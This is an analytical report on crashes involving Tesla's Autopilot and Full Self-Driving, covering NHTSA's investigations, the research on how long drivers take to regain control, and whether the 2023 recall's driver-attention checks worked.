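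NHTSA had identified 16 crashes involving emergency or road maintenance vehicles when it upgraded the case to a full engineering analysis, EA22002. For the crashes with video, it calculated that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) also reported that Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact, on average. The collision warning sounded immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and emergency braking activated in about half.

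The late shut-offs matter more for how little time they left drivers than for their effect on the crash records. A driver who has not been watching cannot identify the problem, choose a response and carry it out in under a second, so returning control at that point is of no practical use. NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of using the shut-offs to make the records show that Autopilot was off when the car crashed. The timing would not have misled its investigators, because they counted crashes in which Autopilot was in use during the approach.

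NHTSA had more detailed data for eleven of these crashes. None of the eleven drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet the cars detected hands on the wheel in every case. Tesla applied no other test of attention, so by its measure the drivers were complying. Nine cars gave no attention warning before the final minute, and four of those gave none at all during the last period of Autopilot use. In the NTSB's cases, by contrast, the cars mostly failed to detect the drivers' hands.

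### The 956 crashes in EA22002

By the end of August 2023 NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes. It sorted them as follows.

| NHTSA's classification | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver appeared to switch off Autosteer unintentionally | 111 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| The evidence was inconclusive | 131 |
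| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 |
| The car was using FSD Beta | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the first three groups, 467 crashes in all. Of the 211 frontal crashes, 13 were fatal, killing 14 people. In one of these, the Warrenton crash, a Model Y hit a turning tractor-trailer. In a nonfatal crash in North Carolina in March 2023, another Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it, and the bus and child in time to avoid hitting the child or at least reduce the harm.

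For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to measure the hazard visible time.

| Hazard visible time | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A short calculation shows what these times mean. Suppose a driver travelling at speed $v$ takes a time $r$ to react and then brakes with deceleration $a$. The car needs a distance of $vr + v^2/2a$ to stop. If the hazard is visible for a time $t$ before the car would reach it, the available distance is $vt$. The driver can therefore stop if

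$$t \geq r + \frac{v}{2a}.$$

At 70 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly on a dry road, at 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity, needs to see a hazard about 3.8 seconds before reaching it in order to stop in time. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 4.8 seconds. So in the 59 crashes where the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, a driver who was watching could usually have stopped without needing to steer around it. At 21 mph, a driver with the faster reaction time needs only 2.2 seconds, so the three or four seconds available in Culver City should have been enough.

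With only two seconds, the same driver at 70 mph would still hit the obstacle at about 62 mph. Braking would remove roughly a fifth of the car's energy, which may help the people involved, but it would not prevent the crash. In the 42 crashes in the two-to-five-second group, the outcome for an attentive driver would have depended on the speed and on whether there was room to steer.

Drivers usually responded far too late or not at all. NHTSA could identify the driver's response from the car's data in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

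### Why these figures are not a crash rate

The 82% figure describes drivers who crashed, so it doesn't measure how often drivers on Autopilot fail to react to hazards. Suppose 1,000 drivers on Autopilot approach a stopped fire truck that their cars have not detected. If 990 brake in time, nobody investigates those cases. The other ten crash, and investigators find that every driver they examine braked late or not at all. One would expect a high percentage among crashes with visible hazards whether inattention is common or rare among drivers as a whole.

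NHTSA's sample was not random, because it started with crashes in which somebody had alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency could study 446 of them, from early 2018 to August 2022, in depth using evidence such as onboard video and data logs. The other 510 came from reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order, and for many of these the agency relied on Tesla's written accounts. The figures for how long the hazard was visible come only from crashes in the first group that had adequate data. Severe crashes are probably overrepresented, since Tesla's remote reporting mostly picks up those that set off an airbag or a similar device.

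Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven on Autopilot and a complete count of the crashes during those miles, a count that even Tesla does not have. Showing that Autopilot made crashes more likely would then require comparing that rate with the rate for manual driving on similar roads, but NHTSA's analysis has no matching set of manual crashes.

In EA22002, the agency relied on the circumstances of the crashes, tests of the cars and comparisons with similar systems from other manufacturers, rather than on a rate. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that Tesla had combined a system that invited confidence with weak measures for keeping drivers engaged, and that the resulting "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Tesla had already filed the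 December 2023 recall by then. The agency had taken seven years to go from describing extended distraction as foreseeable to treating it as evidence of a defect.

### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has been investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or airborne dust, since October 2024. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when their view is too poor and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

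NHTSA had identified nine incidents by March 2026, one of them fatal. Tesla reported the fatal crash to the agency seven months after it happened and began work on an update to the detection software the next day, in June 2024. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. Limits in how Tesla labelled its data may have left some crashes unreported.

The driver's situation in these cases differs from that in Williston. Glare that blinds a camera can also dazzle a person, so the hazard may be visible only briefly to both. A driver squinting into the sun knows that the view is bad, but cannot know without an alert how much worse it is for the car.

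On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars. The agency has to take that step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). Electrek reported that investigators were looking at six more incidents that might be related. NHTSA sent Tesla new questions in July, and in August, with the analysis still open, it gave the company more time to answer some of them (NHTSA, 2026, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*).

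In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into cars that broke traffic laws with FSD engaged. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The agency started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In six of the reports, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with another vehicle. NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions in December 2025. The inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation in March 2026, when Electrek described it as one of three concurrent federal investigations of FSD. The third concerns Tesla's crash reporting.

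An early news report that driver assistance was "engaged" reveals very little about its role in a crash, as a recent case shows. On 19 June 2026 a Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had engaged FSD, but *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (NTSB, 2026) reports that the car's data indicate he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The NTSB and NHTSA are both investigating, and the NTSB has not determined a cause. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016. Some of those crashes may turn out to have little to do with what the automation did.

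### What "visible to an attentive driver" proves

In many of the crashes, the driver was at least partly at fault for missing a hazard that an attentive driver would have seen. The Mountain View driver would have had a chance to correct the steering if he had been looking at the road instead of his phone. In Williston and Delray Beach, the cars were also travelling well above the speed limit.

Hazard visible time measures only how long an attentive driver would have had to respond. It doesn't explain why the driver wasn't watching. NHTSA had the same seven-second figure in 2017, when it found no defect, as it did later, when it changed its mind about Autopilot. A long hazard visible time is good evidence that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash, but it doesn't settle whether the manufacturer should have done more to make sure the driver was watching.

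The case against the design needs other evidence, and the best is how few warnings the cars gave. Among the eleven drivers at emergency scenes for whom NHTSA had detailed data, most had received no recent warning, and all had their hands on the wheel. If most drivers had crashed after ignoring repeated alarms, Tesla could fairly say that it had done its part. In a larger set of crashes, NHTSA found that drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second of 37 out of 43. This is weaker evidence because some of them may have grabbed the wheel when they saw the crash coming, but a late grab would not explain the absence of earlier warnings. Tesla relied on drivers' attention for safety but checked it with a test that inattentive people could pass.

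This supports the claim that Autopilot failed to keep drivers attentive, but it doesn't establish that Autopilot made them inattentive, and the field studies are divided on that. The failure to keep drivers attentive is enough reason to criticize the design. A manufacturer that relies on drivers to catch its system's mistakes has a reason to check that they are watching, whatever made them look away.

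The standard used in these calculations is also a problem, because it assumes an "attentive driver" who sees a hazard and responds to it, as anyone would in an ordinary car. Someone supervising Autopilot may see the same hazard and reasonably expect the car to respond, because it usually does. A driver using FSD can see a red light from far away, but cannot tell that the car will run it until the car fails to slow down where it normally would. By then, much of the time in which the hazard was visible has passed.

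## How long taking back control takes, and how it fails

After seeing a hazard, a driver using Autopilot still has to realize that the car will not respond, decide what to do and do it before the car reaches the hazard. In studies, mostly in simulators, drivers usually took an average of two to three seconds to do this. But most of those drivers were responding to an alarm, and the driver of a Level 2 car usually has to notice the problem without one.

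### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a driver looks up from the car's screen when a trailer is across the road ahead. The driver has to notice the trailer, work out that it is in the way and that the car is not slowing, choose between braking and steering, get a hand or foot to the controls, and act. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) describe much the same sequence in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The stages can overlap, since a foot may start moving before the driver has decided how hard to brake. The car then needs time and distance to slow down.

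Takeover time usually means the time between the alarm or hazard and the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that the measurement generally ends when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10%. So after a takeover time of two seconds, the car has only begun to slow. Takeover time also doesn't measure whether the driver chose the right action.

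Automation can prolong the second stage, working out what is happening, because the driver may wait to see whether the car will brake. At 70 mph, the car travels 103 feet for each second the driver waits.

### Takeovers without an alarm

A Level 3 car prompts the driver to take over, but at Level 2 drivers have to start most takeovers unprompted. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* that simpler systems often cannot detect when they have left the conditions they were designed for, so they do not warn the driver.

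*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes track tests of Level 2 cars from two manufacturers, based on two real crashes from 2022, one on a bend and one at roadworks. Neither car asked the driver to take over in any test, although the systems gave other warnings in some of them. The paper concludes that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds for a takeover that involves braking and 1.87 seconds for one that involves steering. The times are a poor guide to what an unprepared driver needs, because they come from two experienced drivers who knew what was coming and followed rules about when to step in.

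Most unprompted takeovers are not emergencies. Schwager and colleagues asked 17 Porsche employees to commute with a cruise control that adjusts speed for bends and speed limits but does not steer, and to record why they intervened. They intervened about 20 times per drive, most often because they wanted the car to drive differently, for example faster through a curve. A driver can therefore take over hundreds of times without ever having to do it quickly.

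Unprompted takeovers are also hard to time because there is no alarm to measure from. A driver who brakes three seconds after a truck comes into view may have been slow to notice it, or may have noticed it at once and waited to see whether the car would respond.

### What laboratory studies measured

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies involving 4,556 participants. Average takeover times across the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the average for Level 2 automation was 2.14 seconds.

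The most useful results compare conditions within the same study, because everything else stays roughly the same.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Ample time before the hazard, compared with little time | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, compared with free hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
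| A hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| An alarm, compared with no alarm | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

The result for closed eyes comes from five studies at most. Laboratory averages may also understate how long drivers take to regain control on the road. Participants who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time, but a Tesla driver who meets a crossing truck after months of uneventful driving is probably taking over for the first time.

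People also took longer to take over when they had more time, so a slow takeover doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have been faster. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton reported takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, a range that Wang and Zhou cite as a reason to report whole distributions instead of averages. But these takeovers happened in non-critical situations, and *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* notes that the participants had no time limit. The range shows how long people may take to resume driving when nothing is urgent. It doesn't show that a driver facing a stopped fire truck might need 25 seconds to brake, although a driver who doesn't realize that an alert is urgent might well respond at the slow end of the range.

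The 2.14-second average for Level 2 is not a measurement of Autopilot either. Only 62 of the 520 averages involved Level 2 systems, and only 34 came from takeovers without an alarm. Almost all the studies used simulators. The analysis also left out experiments that required participants to keep a hand on the wheel, which Tesla tells its drivers to do. Drivers who follow that instruction might start steering sooner than these participants did, while drivers who have come to trust the car over several months might start later.

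Comparisons between studies can also mislead. Across studies, average takeover times were shorter without an alarm (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), even though adding an alarm within a study made people faster. This is probably because experiments without alarms more often involved Level 2 automation, where participants were already supposed to be watching the road.

There is less evidence from real cars than from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from a study of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, well below the simulator average. They warn against designing for any average, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82. So where the typical driver is slow, the slowest drivers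 are likely to be much slower.

### What happens after the driver steps in

Even after a driver has successfully taken back control, the car may still be getting closer to a collision. Wang and Zhou's collection of 16,446 real takeovers is the best evidence on this, because each clip covers the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after the system switched off.

In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun one or the other before the system switched off, but their median head start was only 0.08 seconds.

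The study measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by how fast the gap is closing. In 2,031 of the events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

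This sounds worse than it is. If the gap is $s$, the closing speed is $c$, and the driver brakes with deceleration $b$ behind a vehicle moving at constant speed, the time to collision changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{s}{c}\right) = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}.$$

Time to collision keeps falling until the braking rate $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$, where $c$ is the closing speed and $s$ is the gap. Avoiding a collision takes only half that much braking, $c^2/2s$. If a gap of 40 metres is closing at 10 metres per second, a driver who brakes at 2 m/s² will match the other vehicle's speed with 15 metres to spare, but the time to collision will first dip from 4 seconds to about 3.9. Time to collision can therefore fall even when the driver is braking hard enough. We also can't tell from the data what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

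For Autopilot, the study supports the general point that danger doesn't end when the driver touches the brake. But it can't provide a takeover time for Autopilot, because Teslas account for four of its 99 vehicle models and about a third of the clips show openpilot, an independent driver-assistance system, controlling the car. The researchers reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 97 in which the car was closing fast on a vehicle that was visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded signals. They could not tell whether a sensor or some other component was responsible. Drivers of many makes evidently have to step in when their cars may not have registered another vehicle properly.

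### The last eleven seconds at Key Largo

In the Key Largo crash, the driver was reaching for a dropped phone as his Model S approached a T-junction at 62 mph (27.7 metres per second). According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, he accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) if he had been watching. At that speed, he would have had at least 11 seconds before reaching it.

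The stopping distance is again $d = vr + v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the speed, $r$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration. For an attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard at 7 m/s²,

$$d = 27.7 \times 1.5 + \frac{27.7^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 42 + 55 \approx 96 \text{ metres}$$

after rounding, which the car covers in about 3.5 seconds at 62 mph. The driver therefore had to start reacting at least 3.5 seconds before impact. The calculation assumes a dry, level road, a constant speed until the brakes bite, full braking at once, and a parked car right at the junction. It ignores the option of steering around the obstacle.

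Averages from Zhang and colleagues can stand in for slower drivers.

| Reaction time | Where the figure comes from | Distance needed to stop | Latest time to start reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | Assumption for an attentive driver | 96 metres | 3.5 seconds before impact |
| 2.14 seconds | Average for Level 2 | 114 metres | 4.1 seconds |
| 2.72 seconds | Average for all conditions | 130 metres | 4.7 seconds |
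| 3.61 seconds | Average while holding a device | 155 metres | 5.6 seconds |

Eleven seconds was enough for all of these drivers. But Autopilot aborted only 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 46 metres away. Braking alone takes 55 metres, so even a driver who braked at that instant would have hit the parked car at about 25 mph. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have hit it at about 60 mph, barely slower than with no warning.

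The abort also came with only a visual alert, which was little use because the driver was looking at the floor. In a handful of experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers took back control about 1.4 seconds faster when a sound or vibration was added to a visual alarm or replaced it.

The car's forward collision warning had a stated range of up to 525 feet (160 metres), or 5.8 seconds at that speed. A warning at maximum range would have been just early enough for every driver in the table. The car detected the parked vehicle and a pedestrian beside it, but the collision warning never sounded and the emergency braking never activated. The stated range is a maximum, however, and a car can detect an object without reliably predicting a collision. The plaintiffs' own expert did not conclude that the emergency braking should have activated.

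### Not knowing which functions are on

Some takeovers fail because the driver has taken over part of the driving without realizing it. This is a form of mode confusion, a false belief about which automated functions are active. Autopilot is prone to it because steering and speed control can switch off separately.

In its detailed analysis of crashes from 2018 to 2022, NHTSA found 55 in which the driver appeared to have unknowingly cancelled Autosteer by moving the steering wheel. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but no longer followed the lane. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

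Five seconds is enough time for a car to leave the road. A car six feet wide in the middle of a twelve-foot lane has three feet of space on each side. At 70 mph, if it points one degree off the lane's direction, it drifts sideways at about 1.8 feet per second and reaches the line in roughly 1.7 seconds. A driver who is watching will notice and steer back, but one who thinks Autosteer is still on may see the drift and expect the car to correct it.

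Tesla's design made this mistake easier. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, then switched Autosteer off if they succeeded. The competing systems it tested paused lane centring while the driver steered and resumed it afterwards without further input. Tesla's approach follows a simple logic, that a firm pull on the wheel means the driver wants control, but it discourages the small corrections that would help drivers stay involved.

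NHTSA inferred the drivers' confusion from the circumstances of the crashes, but some drivers may have nudged the wheel while looking elsewhere. The agency considered driver disengagement, together with Autopilot's design, the key factor in these crashes. A driver who corrected the steering while watching the road and misunderstood the result deserves far less blame than one who knocked the wheel while texting, though the crash data may look much the same in both cases.

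When a driver presses the accelerator, it overrides Autopilot's speed control, but the car keeps steering, so Autopilot still seems to be on. The Key Largo driver was pressing the pedal to go faster than the 45 mph that cruise control allowed on that road. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the car displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. He still testified that he thought a car on Autopilot would stop for a parked vehicle.

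Ordinary cruise control also lets the driver speed up with the pedal, and few people find that confusing, but they are still steering, which constantly reminds them that they are driving. Six years after the crash, Tesla and the plaintiffs had the car's data and still disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had disabled the automatic emergency braking, so a driver could hardly have known from one message on the dashboard.

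### The Katy crash

The June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, at first looks like another case of this kind. The driver told police the car was in Full Self-Driving mode and told paramedics it was on "Autopilot", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). According to the arrest affidavit, he was making a food delivery when he changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out".

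But the driver had overridden FSD by flooring the accelerator, according to the NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, and the car went straight on into the house. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had already posted that the driver kept the pedal down even after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concluded that the finding clears FSD in this crash. The evidence makes it very unlikely that the software commanded the acceleration, but the pedal data don't show why the driver's foot was on the accelerator. He may have lost consciousness, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or sped up on purpose. Investigators found searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD too timid" and "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which suggest impatience with the system but don't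 show what he did that evening.

Only some of these explanations involve mode confusion. A driver who floored the accelerator and expected FSD to handle the junction would have been confused about the mode, much like the Key Largo driver, but an unconscious driver would have had no belief about the system.

The driver faces a manslaughter charge. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the victim's daughter and son-in-law, who lived in the house, have also sued both him and Tesla for more than $1 million plus punitive damages. They sued less than a week after the crash, before the NTSB released the pedal data. A claim that FSD drove the car into the house now looks weak. It would be harder to dismiss a claim that the car should not have obeyed the pedal, although Level 2 depends on the driver being able to overrule the automation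 instantly, and a driver may need to accelerate hard to escape a collision. It is less obvious why a car with working cameras should accept full throttle towards the end of a residential street.

### When a warning comes too late

A late warning gives the driver a fair chance only if it leaves enough time to react and then stop or steer clear. At the speed of the Key Largo crash, the drivers in the table would need between 3.5 and 5.6 seconds, and the slowest people would need longer. An abort 1.65 seconds before impact formally returns control to the driver, but no driver could have stopped the car in that time. At highway speed, the same is true of the last-second shut-offs that NHTSA found at emergency scenes.

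Tesla could argue that it owes no warning because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching already. This is a poor defence of a late alarm, since the people who most need an alarm are those who have stopped watching, but it is a good answer to a driver who blames the car for an entirely obvious hazard. The driver at Key Largo deserves criticism for looking away during the earlier seconds, when he could still have prevented the crash, but nobody can fairly blame him for failing to stop in the last 46 metres.

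Liang and colleagues, writing about Level 3 cars, found that outcomes improve when drivers get somewhat more time than they need to take back control, but worsen when they get far too much, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

A car that has detected an obstacle can slow down while it alerts the driver to take over, instead of carrying on or handing back all control at once. Liang and colleagues describe Level 3 systems that do this, and nothing in the definition of Level 2 prevents a manufacturer from doing the same. At 62 mph, a car covers the last 46 metres in 1.65 seconds. Slowing to 45 mph beforehand would increase that to about 2.3 seconds, which is still too short for most drivers to stop, so the car would have to start braking well before the point at which Autopilot disengaged.

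## How Tesla checks attention, and what the 2023 recall changed

A car can warn an inattentive driver early only if it can detect the inattention. For years Tesla relied on a sensor that measured force on the steering wheel. In 2021 it began using a cabin camera as well, and in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention.

### What a steering wheel can detect

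The sensor measures torque, or twisting force. When Autopilot has detected no torque for a set time, the screen displays a message to hold the wheel. If the driver doesn't respond, the car sounds chimes and eventually issues a strikeout. The driver can clear the warning before then by pulling slightly on the wheel.

Torque is an unreliable sign even of whether someone is holding the wheel. If the driver's left and right hands pull down on opposite sides of a wheel of radius $r$ with forces $F_L$ and $F_R$, the net torque is

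$$\tau = r(F_L - F_R).$$

The torque from two hands resting evenly on the wheel cancels out, so a careful driver can get a warning to hold a wheel they are already holding. One hand hanging from the rim does produce torque, even if the driver is reading a phone held in the other.

Holding the wheel is also a poor sign of attention, as Shutko and colleagues found by comparing it with where drivers looked. The sensor detected the Williston driver's hands for an average of only three and a half seconds per warning, enough to keep Autopilot running.

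NHTSA found the same weakness in the crashes it analysed in detail, where drivers had crashed on Autopilot "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". This is limited evidence on its own, because if nearly all drivers met the criteria, nearly all who crashed would have met them too. But many of these drivers had at least five seconds to see the hazard and did little or nothing, so meeting the criteria didn't show that they were watching the road. Some other manufacturers were already tracking drivers' eyes, and NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a permissive system.

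### Alert intervals and the cabin camera

How long Autopilot waits before reminding the driver has varied with the car's speed and software. The Culver City driver's software allowed ten minutes, long enough for a car to travel about four miles at just under 25 mph.

Shortening the interval between reminders has limited benefit. Even if the car waits only 30 seconds, it travels more than half a mile in that time at 70 mph. In most of the crashes that NHTSA could measure, the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds. Reminders would have to come every few seconds to catch a lapse during the approach to a stopped truck, and drivers would be unlikely to tolerate that. Timed reminders can encourage a habit of attention, but they will rarely interrupt the lapse that leads to a crash.

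A camera can check a driver's attention continuously. In 2021 Tesla began using the cabin camera above the rearview mirror to detect inattention and alert drivers on Autopilot, according to the release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*. Many older Teslas have no cabin camera and still depend on steering-wheel torque. Even in cars that had one, its role was unclear to outsiders, and in May 2024 NHTSA was still asking Tesla how the camera's readings affected the warnings.

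Tesla tried out penalties on people testing early versions of FSD. Not a Tesla App reported that, under one early rule, a tester who got three strikes couldn't use FSD on city streets until Tesla chose to reset the count, which it was slow to do. That rule was harsher than anything Tesla later imposed on ordinary Autopilot users, though testers were using experimental software and had more reason to expect strict terms.

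### The five parts of the recall

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars. Tesla sent the new software over the air, so owners didn't have to visit a workshop. Tesla's page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, says that cars with a cabin camera and newer computers got the update first, and that the recall did not disable Autosteer on any car.

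In NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla about the recall, the agency matched each change to a problem.

| Problem | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancelled Autosteer without realizing it | Added an optional setting that turns Autosteer and cruise control on with a single pull, and off together |
| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | Made attention checks stricter near traffic controls on those roads |
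| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Increased monitoring just after engagement |
| Drivers stopped supervising during a trip | Introduced a one-week suspension for repeated strikeouts |
| Alerts were small and badly placed | Enlarged the text and moved it higher on the centre screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

The single-pull setting is the best idea of the five. When a driver turns the wheel too hard, it cancels cruise control along with Autosteer, and the driver feels the car slow down. The driver still has to react quickly, but sudden slowing is much harder to miss than a small change on a screen.

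The stricter checks near traffic controls would have applied to a crash like the one in Key Largo, where the car ran a stop sign. They would probably have made no difference in Williston or Delray Beach, where the trucks had to give way and the Teslas faced no sign or signal. Tesla also still let drivers use Autopilot on such roads.

Closer monitoring right after Autopilot is switched on is relevant to the Delray Beach crash, which happened about ten seconds after the driver turned it on. Tesla later changed how sensitive this check is and how long it collects readings. NHTSA didn't specify in its letter whether the check became stricter or looser.

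A driver gets a strike for ignoring escalating alerts or needing too many of them, and three strikes make a strikeout. Tesla suspends Autopilot for a week after five strikeouts, or after three if the car has no cabin camera. A driver whose car has a camera can therefore collect about fifteen strikes before losing Autopilot for more than a single trip. This is still stricter than the old rule, which let a driver with strikeouts, like the one in the Key Largo crash, turn Autopilot back on for the next trip.

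Under such a rule, the one driver with 12 strikeouts in Mueller and colleagues' month-long study would have been due for a suspension in the second week, assuming the strikeouts came at even intervals. None of the other drivers had enough strikeouts to lose Autopilot. The penalty therefore affects the most persistent offenders, not drivers with ordinary lapses. It also depends entirely on detection, and a driver who reads a phone with one hand on the wheel may never get a strike from the torque sensor.

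Larger alerts should help drivers who are looking at or near the screen, but they don't help someone searching the floor for a phone.

### Why Tesla agreed to the recall

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023. On 5 December, Tesla decided on a recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Two days later, 52 days after the first presentation, it was building cars with the new software. That left little time to test the changes on ordinary drivers. NHTSA later asked Tesla whether it had tested each change with human participants and whether it had predicted how many crashes each would prevent.

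The recall was a limited admission by Tesla. The company stated in a federal filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient and that the problem affected every recalled car. But it described the danger as "driver misuse" and repeated that drivers are responsible for keeping their hands on the wheel and watching the road. NHTSA described the same behaviour as a foreseeable result of weak controls.

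The two descriptions lead to different remedies. If a few irresponsible drivers misuse a sound product, it makes sense to warn them and suspend the worst offenders. If the design lets ordinary drivers' attention drift, Tesla needs to change how Autopilot works for everyone. The recall relies mostly on warnings and suspensions. The single-pull setting is closer to a design change, but Tesla made it optional.

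Tesla also defended letting drivers decide when to use Autopilot. In a statement quoted in EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*, the company argued that customers were "far safer by having the choice." That may be true of people who choose well and then supervise, but the recall was about people who had switched Autopilot on and stopped supervising.

### Whether the recall worked

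By the end of 2025, almost every recalled car had the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 remedied cars, or 98.8% of the total. A car counts as remedied once the software is installed, even if its owner has never turned on the single-pull setting.

On 25 April 2024, the day NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation, it opened a new one, RQ24009, to find out whether the recall remedy was adequate. The opening document, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), records 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, with no reported injuries. In nine of them the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, in six the car lost grip, and in five the driver appeared to have cancelled Autosteer by accident. The same three types of crash had led to the recall.

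The update didn't eliminate the problem, since twenty crashes followed it, but that number is not enough to tell whether the update reduced it. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these three types between August 2022 and August 2023, about 17 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is fewer than five a month. The two rates can't be compared fairly because cars received the update gradually, the count was preliminary, and nobody outside Tesla knew how far people had driven on Autopilot in updated cars. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage week by week. It also asked how many warnings each driver had received before a crash and how long before impact the last one came, which would show whether the new checks had any effect on the drivers who crashed.

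In a more direct test, NHTSA engineers covered the cabin camera in cars with and without the update and found no difference in when the warnings began. With the camera covered, a car has to rely on the steering wheel, so the recall apparently didn't change the timing of that older check. This matters most for cars that have no camera. The result was preliminary, and it doesn't show how updated cars behave when the camera has a clear view of the driver.

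The agency's other objection was that drivers could undo part of the remedy. On cars already on the road, the single-pull setting was off unless the owner turned it on in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. Drivers who don't realize that Autosteer can switch off on its own have no reason to look for the setting, so mostly those who already know about the danger will use it.

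Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, including one for cars that skid on wet roads and one for high-speed crashes in turn lanes. NHTSA, which had raised related problems with Tesla before the recall, asked why the updates weren't part of the official remedy.

Tesla's answers were due by July 2024. More than two years later, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the investigation or announced whether the remedy was adequate. Tesla has since stopped selling Autopilot in new cars in the US, so any finding will mainly concern older ones.

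### How FSD monitors drivers now

In 2024 Tesla made the cabin camera the main check on drivers' attention. Notebookcheck reported that drivers who kept their eyes on the road would get far fewer reminders to hold the wheel. According to the release notes in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, a driver can clear a warning by immediately looking back at the road, but continued inattention leads to a strikeout. If the camera can't see the driver's eyes clearly, for instance because the cabin is too dark, the car goes back to relying mainly on torque on the steering wheel.

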